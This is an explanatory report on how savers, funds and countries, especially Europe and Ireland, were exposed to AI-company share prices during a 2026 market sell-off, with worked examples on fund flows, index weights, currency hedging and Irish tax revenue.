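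Other totals are based on where a fund is listed. Exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, are funds that investors buy and sell on a stock exchange like shares. In the first half of 2026, US-listed ETFs took in $1 trillion (Randall 2026, *US-listed ETFs smash records*), and European ETFs and similar commodity products took in €219 billion (Mitra 2026, *European ETF inflows hit record €219bn in H1*). The US-listed funds took in about 80% of the combined amount, the same as Sharma's figure. This does not confirm Sharma's figure, because the totals include bond funds, some US-listed ETFs buy foreign shares, and European savers were putting money into US and global shares.

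### How much of the world market is American

An investor who copied the world market would put most of any new money into US shares. They make up around 65% of the MSCI All Country World Index (ACWI), roughly double their share in the early 1990s, according to Roberts and Wales in *The case for reducing US equity weight*. The US share of the MSCI World Index is higher because that index leaves out emerging markets. It would be about 72% if emerging markets made up a tenth of the ACWI.

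The US makes up less of the world market when all shares are counted. The economist Jim O'Neill, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, valued the US market at about $77 trillion in July, close to half of the world total, in *美国股市是否规模过大了* (2026). MSCI's figure for the US share is higher, probably because it counts only the free float, which leaves out the large government and family stakes that are common in other countries.

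If Sharma's 80% is right, the US share of the flows was 15 percentage points above its weight in the ACWI. Sharma prefers to compare the flows with the US share of the world economy, about 28%, which makes the imbalance look far worse. Corporate earnings are a better yardstick than GDP, because shareholders own companies' profits and American companies earn a lot of theirs abroad. Sharma's colleagues put the US share of global corporate earnings at just under half.

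Business Today (2025) had already quoted Sharma giving the same 80% share of new flows in April 2025. But investors had put almost $1.3 trillion into equity funds by 11 November 2026, twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Коммерсантъ.

### New money and rising prices

The US portion of a saver's portfolio can grow because new money goes into American stocks or because those stocks rise faster than others. Price changes usually have a much bigger effect.

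Suppose savers hold $20 trillion in funds, including $13 trillion in US shares. Over a year they add $1 trillion and put 80% of it into US shares. The table compares the result with three other possible years.

| What happens | US holdings | All holdings | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $13.0 trillion | $20.0 trillion | 65.0% |
| $1 trillion arrives, 80% to the US | $13.8 trillion | $21.0 trillion | 65.7% |
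| $1 trillion arrives, 40% to the US | $13.4 trillion | $21.0 trillion | 63.8% |
| No new money, US shares rise 20% | $15.6 trillion | $22.6 trillion | 69.0% |
| No new money, other shares rise 17% | $13.0 trillion | $21.2 trillion | 61.3% |

Sending 80% of a very large inflow to one country raises its share by only 0.7 percentage points. US stocks would raise the US share by the same amount if they outperformed the rest of the world by a little over 3%, which they can do in a few weeks.

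Something like the last row happened in 2025, when shares outside the United States beat American ones by roughly 17 percentage points. Sharma put the US at nearly 70% of the global benchmark in January 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and by 2026 it was about 65%. Both numbers are rounded and may refer to slightly different indexes, but the US share seems to have fallen while, by Sharma's account, the country was receiving four-fifths of the new money.

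A cap-weighted fund doesn't have to trade when prices change. If it owns 1% of every company in an index and one of them doubles in value, the fund still owns 1% of each, but that company makes up more of the fund. New money doesn't change the mix either, because the manager invests it in the same proportions as the index. Roberts and Wales argue that years of passive investing and US outperformance have made the American position "invisible rather than a bet to be examined".

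Rising prices did the same for AI hardware in 2026. MSCI found that two hardware industry groups, which made up less than a fifth of its world index in January, had supplied nearly 90% of the index's gains by the middle of the year. If those groups started at 19% of the index and the whole index rose by 10%, from 100 to 110, hardware would have grown from 19 to 28, or about 25% of the new total. A saver in a fund tracking the index would have ended up with that larger share without buying or selling anything.

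New money affects how many dollars savers have at risk more than it affects the US share. In the example, the inflow adds $800 billion to American holdings but hardly changes the share. *U.S. ETF inflows hit $202B for second straight month* (Randall, 2026) reports that US-listed ETFs held $15.9 trillion on 27 November, 19.3% more than at the start of the year. Net inflows supplied roughly $1.9 trillion of the increase of about $2.6 trillion. A 10% fall in these funds would therefore cost savers about $1.6 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion in January.

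Flows can also push prices up, which makes the distinction less clear. But $656 billion a year is less than 1% of O'Neill's $77 trillion. Even if every dollar of inflow added five dollars to the market's value, the increase would be about 4% over a year, or half the S&P 500's loss in its worst week of November.

### How much AI comes with an index fund

In April, Meketa's consultants linked about 48% of the US stock market and 37% of the global market to AI. If US stocks are 65% of the global index, American AI companies make up about 31% of the index and foreign ones about 6%. AI companies would then make up only about 17% of the market outside the US.

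A saver with $10,000 in a US index fund therefore had about $4,800 in AI companies. The figure would have been $3,700 in a global fund and $1,700 in a fund that excludes the United States. All three amounts were probably higher by October because AI shares had risen so much.

Emerging markets are a poor escape. The Taiwanese outlet's article *新興市場指數半數押注台韓* (2026) gives the weights of the MSCI Emerging Markets Index on 30 October:

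| Holding | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 28.88% |
| of which the chipmaker TSMC | 15.87% |
| China | About 20% |
| South Korea | 19.66% |
| India | 11.73% |
| Brazil | 3.9% |

TSMC alone has a larger weight in the emerging markets index than India and Brazil combined. Sharma regards the Taiwanese and Korean markets as leveraged bets on the American AI cycle, and MSCI's stress test supports him on Korea. Korean shares fall by 52% in the test's bad scenario, which alone would lower the index by about 10%.

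A cap-weighted index can also leave savers heavily invested in a market just before it declines. O'Neill recalls that Japan made up about 45% of the world's stock market value at its peak around 1990, when the US share was 30%. Anyone who invested worldwide by market value had nearly half their money in Japanese stocks. By 2026 Japan's share was 5% or 6%. The comparison is more a warning about cap weighting than a forecast for the United States, whose share was also close to 50% in the 1980s.

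### Savers outside the United States

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Foreign investors buy into US equities at record rate* that foreign investors bought a record net $426 billion of US shares and fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, months before the rout. Sharma writes that more than 90% of the money Indians invest in foreign shares goes to the United States. Even in South Korea, one of the year's best-performing markets, small investors were buying more American shares, some through funds that use borrowed money.

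Sharma puts foreigners' holdings of US shares at about $25 trillion, more than a quarter of the annual output of all other countries. European savers own a large part of this. He also writes that foreigners own nearly 20% of the market, while the interview says nearly 25%. These figures don't fit together well, because $25 trillion would be almost a third of O'Neill's $77 trillion. Foreign ownership seems to have grown a lot since the early 2000s, but the exact share seems uncertain.

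People who own no shares may also be affected by a fall. Sharma calculates that a 25% drop in US shares could cut consumer spending by about 2% in the United States, purely because shareholders would feel poorer. In most of Europe, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea, the cut could be as much as 1%. His estimates depend on how much less people spend for each dollar they lose on paper. American households are the most exposed. Their shares are worth about three years of disposable income, up from one year's worth three decades ago.

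### Why an inflow is not money in the market

A net inflow measures money going into funds, which isn't the same as money going into the stock market. When a saver puts $1,000 into an index fund, the manager buys $1,000 of shares from somebody else, who now has the cash. The fund has grown, but investors as a group hold the same shares and cash as before. Likewise, investors can't all sell out of AI stocks, because each seller needs a buyer.

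New share issues are the main exception, because the buyers' money goes to the company and the number of shares grows. The largest weekly inflow on record, $120 billion in June, coincided with SpaceX's stock market debut.

Knowing who is selling can therefore be more useful than knowing how much money is flowing in. In Lichtenberg's *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (2026), the economist Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management pointed to the "smart money" getting out of stocks as a sign of a bubble. Sharma describes a similar pattern, in which hedge funds cut their AI holdings while small investors bought whenever prices fell, and kept buying Nvidia even after Jensen Huang left. But hedge funds can't have been the only sellers, because they own only about 1% of US shares, while American households own more than 40%.

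### What flows did during the rout

Investors had already begun to leave US equity funds in September (Bullard, 2026, *Investors Fled US Equity Funds in September*). But in the week that AI shares slumped on 5 November, savers put just over $98 billion into equity funds, according to EPFR, more than in any other week except one in June. This brought inflows over five weeks to a record $364 billion. US funds took in twice as much as they had the week before.

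The table compares net flows into all equity funds with those into US equity funds. The late October figures come from EconoTimes' *Global Equity Funds Extend Six-Week Inflow Run* (2026). The last row comes from 中财网's *AI回报担忧叠加美联储鹰派 全球股市基金14月最大流出* (2026), which also seems to use Lipper's data.

| Week | Data | All equity funds | US equity funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 28 October | Lipper | +$10.2 billion | −$6.7 billion |
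| To 4 November | EPFR | about +$89 billion | +$31.7 billion |
| To 11 November | EPFR | about +$98 billion | +$63.6 billion |
| To 11 November | Lipper | +$51.0 billion | +$6.6 billion |
| Reported on 27 November | Probably Lipper | −$22.7 billion | −$30.6 billion |

Investors pulled money out of global equity funds after the worst week. The outflow reported on 27 November was the largest in 14 months. Investors withdrew $7.6 billion from technology funds but still put $7.3 billion into European equity funds.

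US-listed equity ETFs, by contrast, took in $27.2 billion in the week to 20 November, and technology ETFs took in $4 billion, according to *ETF market surges past $15 trillion in a selloff-driven week* (Randall, 2026). Investors took money out of industrial, energy and health care ETFs. The two sets of figures can both be right, because the dates may differ by a few days and the wider count includes mutual funds, which savers may have sold to buy ETFs.

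The Nasdaq's companies lost more than $4 trillion in value that week, about 150 times what equity ETFs took in.

Passive equity ETFs took in $145 billion in November, up from $100.5 billion in October, even though the S&P 500 fell 3.1%. The Vanguard S&P 500 ETF took in $45.4 billion. Based on Meketa's estimate for US shares, about $22 billion of that went into AI companies, regardless of buyers' views on AI.

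TD Securities, which compiled the figures, cautioned that not all of this was new money. An investor might sell $10,000 of Nvidia shares at a loss to reduce a tax bill and put the proceeds into an S&P 500 ETF. The ETF would record a $10,000 inflow, even though the investor had added no money to the market and had cut their AI exposure by about half.

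## Europe's exposure through its own companies and its US holdings

A German saver with an S&P 500 fund owns the same AI companies as an American with the same fund, though the German stock market has far fewer of them. Europe's exposure to AI therefore looks small when measured by the companies listed there, but much larger when measured by what Europeans own. The argument that Europe offers a refuge from an AI crash is based on the first measure.

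### How MSCI compares countries

In its July country study, MSCI compared national stock markets as of May 2026 by averaging its AI scores for each market's companies, weighted by their size in the index. Taiwan and the Netherlands scored higher than the United States.

One very large company can produce a high average on its own, so MSCI also calculated a version that corrects for concentration:

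Adjusted score = average score × (1 − HHI)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared weights of all the companies in a market. It is 1 if the market has a single company and close to 0 if it has many small ones. MSCI's third measure is the share of a market's companies that score 10 or more, regardless of size.

Three invented markets, all with an average score of 35, show how the measures differ. In market A, a chip company that scores 60 makes up half of the index. Ten smaller companies make up the other half, and two of them score 50 while the rest score zero. In market B, an oil company with no AI business makes up half of the index, and ten smaller companies each score 70. Market C has 20 companies of equal size that each score 35.

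| Market | Average score | HHI | Adjusted score | Companies scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0.275 | 25.4 | 3 of 11 |
| B | 35 | 0.275 | 25.4 | 10 of 11 |
| C | 35 | 0.05 | 33.3 | 20 of 20 |

The correction treats A and B alike because HHI measures the concentration of the whole market rather than of its AI business. The count of companies does distinguish them. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Korea all stayed in the top tier on all three measures, which MSCI takes as evidence against the common view that a handful of companies account for their AI exposure.

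That is fair for the number of companies, although a company can reach a score of 10 on news alone. It is less reassuring about losses, because if the chip company in market A falls by 20%, the market falls by 10%, however many smaller AI companies are listed there.

### What European companies sell to the AI industry

MSCI attributes the Dutch position in hardware to lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the dominant supplier of lithography machines. It sells to chipmakers rather than to the cloud companies that run AI, and chipmakers buy more machines when they expect to need more production capacity.

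This can make orders for the machines swing much more than sales of chips. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines, replaces five a year and adds 20 to keep up with demand, so it orders 25. If it then expects demand to grow by 10% instead of 20%, it orders only 15. The equipment maker's orders fall by 40% even though its customer is still expanding. This is probably why European chip-equipment makers were among the companies most affected in MSCI's stress test of a cut in hyperscalers' spending.

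Other European countries have different strengths:

| Market | Where MSCI sees a strong or competitive position |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Hardware, digital infrastructure |
| Germany | Energy for AI, digital infrastructure, AI software, robots and other physical uses of AI |
| France | Energy for AI |
| United Kingdom | Digital infrastructure |
| Belgium | Digital infrastructure |

Germany ranks third in AI software, after the United States and China, and MSCI describes Germany and Korea as strong challengers to the United States in physical applications. But a country can do well in one activity while most of its stock market has little to do with AI. For example, if power-equipment companies that score 40 make up a tenth of a market and every other company scores zero, the market's average is 4.

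The mix of AI activities matters as much as the average exposure. Dutch AI exposure is mostly in hardware, which fell in the summer 2026 correction, while Germany has more in software, which rose. A speaker in MSCI's February talk said that investors who go abroad give up some of the data and application layers of AI and get more of the physical layer. The speaker accurately called this "a slightly diversified mix of AI", but it would have cost investors money that summer.

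Meketa's estimates give a rough idea of how much of the European market is AI. They put AI companies at 37% of the global share index, with companies outside the United States making up about 6 of those 37 percentage points. If emerging markets are a tenth of the index, TSMC accounts for about 1.6 of the 6 points. That leaves at most 4.4 points for developed markets outside the United States. These markets are a quarter of the index, so AI companies make up no more than about 18% of their value. That figure would fall to about 5% if every Taiwanese and Korean stock counted as AI.

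This range covers Japan, Canada and Australia as well as Europe, and it combines AI estimates from April with index weights from October, so it can't give a precise European figure. It does suggest that Europe's figure is well below the 48% that Meketa found in the United States. In line with this, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) found euro-area markets less sensitive to worries about software and AI investment because technology companies make up less of them.

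### What euro-area savers own

Euro-area investors doubled their total holdings of shares over the past decade and quadrupled their holdings of US shares, according to the ECB, so US companies' part of their share portfolios also doubled. Both purchases and rising prices contributed. In the second half of 2025, net purchases of US shares by funds, insurers and other non-banks stalled, but the value of their holdings still rose over the year.

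Investment funds are the biggest euro-area owners of US shares, but they invest other people's money. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) applies the look-through method to the whole euro area, combining data on what funds hold with data on who owns the funds. The five ECB economists, writing in a personal capacity, found that euro-area households had about €440 billion in US technology shares in the third quarter of 2025, mostly through funds. They add that households may not be aware of the concentration, because many of them buy cheap funds that track a global index.

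The €440 billion is a little over €1,200 per person in the euro area, though many people own no funds. It seems to cover only the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. If so, it includes all of Apple's phone business and leaves out Broadcom, Oracle and every AI company outside the United States. The figure was also a year old when the rout began. It is better read as the size of a large, concentrated holding than as a measure of AI exposure.

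A 20% fall in those shares would cost households about €88 billion. The same fall would cost US public pension funds $116 billion to $141 billion, based on Equable's estimate of their AI holdings, which uses a wider list of companies and a later date.

Households also own shares through insurance and pensions, according to Cyprus Mail's *technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026), which reports on another ECB analysis. With unit-linked insurance, a common product, the payout depends on the value of funds the customer chooses, so the customer bears the loss if those funds fall. With a guaranteed policy, the insurer bears the loss first, and most insurers could absorb a good deal. The median European insurer had more than twice the capital that regulators require, according to the ECB. Pension funds were also financially strong, helped by rising share prices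 and by higher interest rates, which reduce the present value of the pensions they owe.

Euro-area statistics leave out Britain, but a British saver with a global index fund is similarly exposed, since about 65% of the fund is in American shares.

### What the ECB warned about in November

The ECB published its next review, the *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), on 18 November, in the middle of the worst week of the rout. It reported that exposure to AI was rising and that the weak points were mostly outside the banks. Euro-area banks themselves would not suffer materially from a fall in AI assets, but they have close links with funds and insurers that might.

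The review also identified exposure through bonds. US technology companies have been selling bonds in euros to help pay for data centres, and Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that the ECB sees this debt as a source of direct exposure for euro-area investors. A cautious saver in a euro bond fund may own some of it, and so depend a little on whether an American company's data centres are profitable, despite owning no shares and taking no currency risk.

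The other concern was that AI companies might not achieve the very fast profit growth built into their share prices. That growth could falter if financing dries up or cheaper AI models take away customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Because companies now borrow to build AI infrastructure, losses could also spread beyond the share market if investors turn pessimistic.

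Central banks might find it hard to respond. In August, Andersson and colleagues warned that policymakers had much less room to cut interest rates or increase government spending than after the dot-com crash. By November the major central banks were raising rates because of higher energy prices, and investors expected further increases. Long-term government bond yields had reached their highest levels in two decades, Xinhua reported, so governments would also have paid more to borrow for a rescue.

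### How the dollar changes a European's loss

A European who owns American shares has two investments in one, the shares and the dollar. The return in euros combines them:

Return in euros = (1 + return in dollars) × (1 + change in the dollar against the euro) − 1

If a European saver has €10,000 in a US index fund and American shares fall by 10%, the holding drops to €9,000. If the dollar also falls by 5% against the euro, the saver loses 5% of that, or €450, and has €8,550 left. The total loss is 14.5%, compared with 10% for an American in the same fund.

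A rising dollar can also reduce the loss. Investors have often bought dollars in a crisis, and if the dollar had risen by 5%, the saver would have lost only 5.5%. It would have had to rise by about 11% to cancel the whole loss. But the dollar has protected European investors less reliably of late. It moved inconsistently in the shocks of 2025 and early 2026, according to the ECB, and its fall in 2025 cost euro-area non-banks about €150 billion on their US shares, though strong share prices hid that loss at the time.

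Currency changes matter even more when shares have hardly moved. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was about 6.6% above its level at the start of the year. If the dollar had lost 5% over the same period, a European investor's gain would have been about 1.3%. A dollar fall of a little over 6% would have wiped out the gain.

Funds can remove most of this risk by hedging. In the example, the fund agrees in advance to sell €10,000 worth of dollars at the original exchange rate, so it gains €500 on the contract if the dollar falls by 5% and loses €500 if the dollar rises by 5%. The table leaves out the cost of the hedge.

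| Dollar against the euro | Loss without a hedge | Loss with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 10% |
| Rises 5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |

The hedged results aren't exactly 10% because the contract covers the original holding, and the shares are now worth less than that.

Hedging can also leave a fund short of cash, as the last row shows. The fund owes €500 on its contract when its shares have fallen, and it may have to pay within days to meet a margin call. If it doesn't have enough cash, it must sell assets. Insurers in the euro area have added to their currency hedges since the spring of 2025, according to the ECB, which makes them safer if the dollar falls but more likely to face margin calls if it jumps. Pension funds cut their hedges in late 2025 and had only recently begun to rebuild them by May 2026.

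### Whether Europe is a refuge

Andersson and colleagues write that European stocks are cheaper relative to company profits than American ones, and that "old economy" businesses dominate the European market. They see few signs there of the excitement that drove up the largest American technology stocks, so European stocks have less to lose if that excitement fades.

European companies also haven't been doing the spending that worries investors. In the year to May 2026, AI companies in the United States increased their capital expenditure by nearly 60%, about ten times as fast as other American companies and much faster than their own revenue grew. MSCI calls the risk of overspending "a predominantly U.S. phenomenon". That is reassuring about a French food company, but much less so about ASML and European makers of power equipment, which get part of their revenue from American spending.

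In the first weeks of 2026, investors worried that AI would take business from software companies, and euro-area shares briefly did better than American ones. War then broke out in the Middle East at the end of February, and energy prices rose. The ECB found that euro-area shares fell behind because the region imports so much of its energy. Investors who had moved money to Europe to avoid AI risk had taken on energy risk instead. Energy supplies were still disrupted in November.

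In late November, investors kept putting money into European equity funds while withdrawing it from US ones. This is only weak evidence that Europe was a refuge, because some of the money may have gone into Irish or Luxembourg funds that buy American shares.

The protection a European fund offers depends on what happens to companies outside AI. The table compares a global index fund, which has 65% in US shares and 37% in AI companies, to a fund with no US shares and 17% in AI companies. The second fund stands in for a European one, though it probably has more in AI because it includes Taiwan and Korea. Losses are in euros and assume that only the dollar changes value.

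| What happens | Loss on global fund | Loss on fund without US shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall 20%, others don't move | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| AI shares fall 20%, others fall 5% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| The same, and the dollar falls 5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |

The fund without US shares loses less in every case. In the first row it loses less than half as much as the global fund, but in the second it loses almost three-quarters as much, because most of its loss there comes from companies unrelated to AI. A weaker dollar widens the gap again.

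The second row is closer to past experience than the first. European and American share prices have historically moved together, and Andersson and colleagues conclude that an American correction would affect the euro area too. They also give a reason to expect a correction even if investors have priced AI shares sensibly. While a technology is new and small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can spread that risk by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would hurt nearly every company, and investors can no longer spread the risk. They then want a higher return for holding shares, so they pay less for them.

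A higher required return can lower share prices sharply. A share that pays €5 a year forever is worth €100 to an investor who wants a 5% return (€5 ÷ 0.05) but about €83 to one who wants 6%, a drop of 17% with no change in profits. If AI raises the payment to €6, the share is worth €100 again. Andersson and colleagues think that in past technological revolutions the higher required return has usually outweighed the higher profits, though nobody could have known the timing in advance.

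If this argument is right, AI risk eventually becomes a risk to the whole economy, which weakens the idea of a refuge. The idea perhaps holds up better in the short run. AI adoption in Europe is "steady if unspectacular", in the economists' phrase, so an AI disappointment in 2026 would have hit most European companies' profits less than those of Nvidia's suppliers.

The more direct objection to calling Europe a refuge is that European stocks protect only the people who own them. A Spanish worker whose pension is in a global index fund has the losses in the table's middle column, not the right-hand one, no matter how few AI companies trade in Madrid. The worker could switch to a European fund, but the pension would then miss most of the gains if American AI companies recovered, and would depend much more on European energy costs.

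### How American losses could reach European markets

Losses on American shares could spread to European shares through investment funds. When investors withdraw money, a fund pays them first from its cash. Euro-area equity funds held about 4% of their assets in cash at the start of 2020 and about 2% six years later, according to the ECB. If investors withdraw 5% from a €100 million fund that has €2 million in cash, the fund has to sell at least €3 million of shares, and it may sell European shares if those have fallen less.

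Flows into American technology funds react more strongly to economic news, interest rates and changes in investors' mood than flows into broader American or European funds, according to the analysis that Cyprus Mail describes. The US technology boom was the main reason euro-area money had gone into American shares in recent years, so the flow could reverse quickly if the boom ended.

Forced selling seems less dangerous for big American shares than for riskier bonds, though. A fund can sell €3 million of Microsoft in moments without moving the price, while high-yield bonds may take days to sell and fetch much less than their last recorded value. Households have also been calmer than other investors. After the Middle East war began, funds that mainly serve households lost less money to withdrawals than those that serve institutions.

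Households that lose money on shares might spend less, which would hurt even European companies that have never sold anything to an AI developer. But the loss on American technology shares alone is too small to reduce spending much. Euro-area households hold €440 billion of these shares, so a 25% fall would cost them €110 billion. If they cut spending by three cents for each euro lost, consumption would fall by about €3.3 billion, or 0.04% of the roughly €8 trillion they spend in a year.

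Sharma estimates that a 25% fall in American shares could cut consumption by as much as 1% in most of Europe, but a cut that large would take much bigger losses than these. If households spend three cents less for each euro they lose, they would have to lose about €2.7 trillion. Losses on their other American shares and their pensions would account for part of that, but probably not all. European shares would have to fall heavily too, or companies would have to cut jobs and investment as credit became more expensive.

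## Exposure in Ireland, Greece and Israel

A country can depend on AI companies even if none are listed on its stock exchange. American technology groups employ thousands of people in Ireland and pay a large part of its taxes, but their shares trade in New York. Greece's stock market consists mostly of banks and utilities. Israel has its own chip and software companies, and many of its savers also own US index funds.

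Nearly all the figures below are for Ireland. We found no comparable figures for Greece or Israel in autumn 2026, so the passages on those countries explain how AI losses could reach them but not how large the losses were.

### What the Irish share index holds

The Iseq All-Share index covers the companies on the Dublin exchange. Its large members include the banks AIB and Bank of Ireland, the airline Ryanair and the food company Glanbia, none of which sells AI. The building materials company Kingspan is a partial exception, because it also makes raised floors for data centres. Companies like it may explain why MSCI finds Ireland strong in data centre equipment.

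The Dublin index moved little on two days of the worst week of the rout. It rose 0.32% on Monday 16 November, when Wall Street fell on worries about AI and Nvidia, according to The Irish Times' *Global shares decline as AI and Nvidia jitters send shock waves* (2026). The Irish Times' *Global shares dragged down by fall off in AI and oil stock* (2026) reported that it slipped 0.13% to 14,777.60 two days later. These small moves are consistent with a market that has few AI companies, but two days can't establish how Dublin did over all of October and November.

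### Funds in Dublin and the savings of Irish people

Irish residents held €7,063 billion in shares, bonds and funds at the end of June 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Securities Holdings Statistics* (2026). Of that, €2,720 billion was issued in the United States. A 10% fall in the value of those American securities would be a loss of €272 billion, or roughly €50,000 for every person in Ireland.

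Irish people would lose far less than that. A fund with its legal home in Dublin counts as an Irish resident even if all its investors live in Germany, and investment funds hold 74% of the €7,063 billion. The total also counts some money twice, because residents own €839 billion of fund shares and some of those funds are Irish. Ireland earns fees and wages from running the funds, so a fall would reduce its income somewhat, but the funds' investors would bear the loss on the shares.

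Irish households own much less. The Irish Examiner's *Irish household wealth rises to record €1.4 trillion* gives figures for their pensions, insurance and deposits. *Retail Investments by Irish Households* (Meehan, Power and Corpuz, 2026) adds up the shares, bonds and funds they hold in their own names.

| What households held at the end of March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All financial assets | €643.8 billion |
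| Insurance and pension entitlements | €312 billion |
| Cash and deposits | €222.5 billion |
| Shares, bonds and funds in their own names | €35.1 billion |
| of which shares in the Magnificent Seven | €1.6 billion |

The Magnificent Seven made up 11% of the shares that Irish households owned directly. The proportion was 9% for shares held through Irish custodians, the firms that keep securities for their clients, and 22% for those held through custodians elsewhere in the euro area, many of which serve online trading platforms. Households' holdings grew fastest at these foreign custodians, from €950 million in early 2020 to €6.1 billion in early 2026.

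Meehan and colleagues also find a "home bias", since Irish issuers account for 44% of what households hold. That figure probably overstates how Irish the portfolios are, because an S&P 500 fund domiciled in Dublin counts as Irish even though it holds only American stocks.

Looking through the funds to the shares they hold removes that problem. *Uncovering the composition of Irish households' holdings via investment funds* (Moreno, 2026) finds that American companies made up 61% of the shares that households owned through Irish-based funds in September 2025, compared with 29% of the shares they owned directly. The Magnificent Seven accounted for 17% of the shares in the funds. The funds held thousands of different securities, but 94% of the value of their shares was in companies that households also owned directly. Someone who buys a fund to diversify may therefore be increasing their exposure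 to a company they already own, such as Microsoft.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of €3.1 billion for households' stake in the seven companies, or 0.5% of their financial assets. They owned €1.6 billion directly and about €1.5 billion through equity funds, which is 17% of the roughly €9 billion they had in those funds. A 20% fall would have cost them around €620 million. The estimate uses figures from different dates and leaves out other AI companies, but even a total three times as large would be small compared with €222.5 billion in deposits.

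### Irish pensions

Pensions and insurance are worth nine times as much as the investments households hold in their own names, and neither study covers them. The Irish Times' *Here’s why Irish pension holders should pay attention to the tech sell-off* (2026) told readers that their retirement pots "in all likelihood" held Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, and would soon hold Anthropic. That is a safe assumption for anyone in a global share fund. The article doesn't give the size of these holdings, and no official figures were found for what Irish pensions ultimately hold through funds.

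Suppose that between 30% and 60% of the €312 billion is in global shares, and that 37% of that amount is in AI companies, as Meketa's consultants estimated for the world market in April. Irish pensions and insurance policies would then have between €35 billion and €69 billion in AI companies. A 20% fall in those shares would cost them between €7 billion and €14 billion, at least ten times the loss on households' other holdings of the Magnificent Seven.

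Employers that have promised a set pension may have to make up a shortfall, so savers would not bear all of the loss. Workers close to retirement often have more of their money in bonds, so the same fall would hurt them less than it would a 35-year-old, though the younger worker has decades to recover.

The Central Bank of Ireland considered Irish households less exposed to financial markets than those in other countries, partly because housing makes up two-thirds of their wealth, according to *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks could 'spill over'*, an Irish Examiner report on the bank's November 2025 review. Gabriel Makhlouf (2026), the central bank's governor, said in May in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2026:1* that Irish banks also had limited direct exposure to the big American technology shares.

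### Technology jobs and the taxes they bring in

Ireland's larger exposure is through jobs and taxes. Technology companies, most of them foreign-owned, provide just over 6% of Irish jobs but 17% of all income tax and more than 20% of corporation tax, according to finance ministry research reported in Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* (2026). The average technology job therefore brings in about three times as much income tax as the average job elsewhere in the economy.

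Some of that income tax can fall with share prices before anyone loses a job. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which Ireland taxes as income when employees receive them. If an engineer is due €50,000 in shares on top of a salary and the share price drops by 30%, the engineer receives €15,000 less. At a top tax rate of about 50%, the state loses about €7,500.

Corporation tax reacts more slowly, because companies pay it on profits. A sell-off in Nvidia shares doesn't itself reduce Apple's tax bill. Ireland would lose corporation tax if the slump cut the profits companies book there, or if companies moved those profits elsewhere.

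A few companies pay so much tax in Ireland that their decisions noticeably affect the national budget. Large multinationals must now pay a top-up that brings their tax rate to a global minimum of 15%. Microsoft has reported €654 million in such taxes due in 2026, and Apple owes €1.2 billion in February 2027, according to the business news site The Currency. Ireland's ordinary rate on trading profits is 12.5%, so if the top-up simply adds 2.5 percentage points, Apple's payment implies about €48 billion of profit and €6 billion of ordinary tax. The true amounts differ because of tax allowances, but the ordinary tax is probably still several times the top-up.

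The finance ministry tries to separate the dependable part of corporation tax from the rest, which it calls a windfall:

Windfall = actual corporation tax − what the tax would have raised if it had grown in line with the domestic economy since 2014

The ministry forecasts a windfall of €20 billion for 2026, more than twice the €8.5 billion of extra spending and tax cuts that the government planned in July for its 2027 budget. As an example with invented figures, if the tax raised €5 billion in the base year and €30 billion now, and the domestic economy doubled in between, the windfall would be €20 billion. The Central Bank warned in May that the budget might be in deficit without corporation tax, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Ireland's financial system at an increasing risk from global events* (2026).

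Only part of the windfall reflects AI exposure, because drug companies pay some of it and technology companies paid large sums before the AI boom. The Currency also objects that the formula is out of date, because multinationals that once moved profits to Ireland on paper have since added staff, factories and data centres there. These are harder to move than a patent, which makes the tax less vulnerable to a change in tax planning. But they also tie Ireland more closely to the companies' actual business, which perhaps makes the tax more vulnerable to a slump in technology.

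### The data centre boom in Ireland

Ireland had also become dependent on AI spending for growth. Data centres accounted for 13% of Irish imports by the summer, according to The Irish Times' *Targeted supports more critical amid a gradual economic slowdown* (2026). In July, *The impact of AI on the labour market is still not clear* (2026), by the business group Ibec, put investment in computing equipment and software at €6 billion over the previous 12 months. Ibec expected AI-related trade to double over five years. Robert Kelly, the Central Bank's chief economist, said investment in AI and data centres was offsetting the damage from high energy prices. The bank raised its forecast for domestic growth in 2026 to 3.3%.

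Irish officials prefer to measure the economy by modified domestic demand, which adds up spending by households, government and business and leaves out some multinational transactions that distort Irish GDP. It doesn't subtract imports. A company that brings €100 million of servers into Ireland adds €100 million to the measure, though most of the money goes to manufacturers abroad. A halt to data centre investment would therefore reduce the measure by more than it reduced Irish incomes, though builders, electricians and engineers would still lose work.

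### The official estimate of a slump

In July Ireland's finance ministry estimated how a fall in US share prices caused by AI would affect the country. In its central scenario, US shares fall by around 10% and recover gradually, and Irish domestic demand is 1.6% lower within a year than it would otherwise have been.

| Part of the Irish economy | Effect of a 10% fall in US shares |
|---|---|
| Investment | −4.5% |
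| Exports | −2.6% |
| Household consumption | −0.7% |
| Employment growth | −0.7 percentage points |

The officials expected the shock to arrive through household wealth, credit, exports, and multinationals' investment and hiring. Investment falls more than six times as far as consumption, which suggests that cuts by companies matter far more than losses on savings. This is consistent with most Irish households owning few shares. The ministry expected wealthier households to be hit harder because they are more likely to own the shares that fall.

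A 20% fall would reduce domestic demand by about 3.25%. The Central Bank forecast growth of about 3% a year up to 2028, so the milder scenario would roughly halve a year's growth and the severe one would wipe it out.

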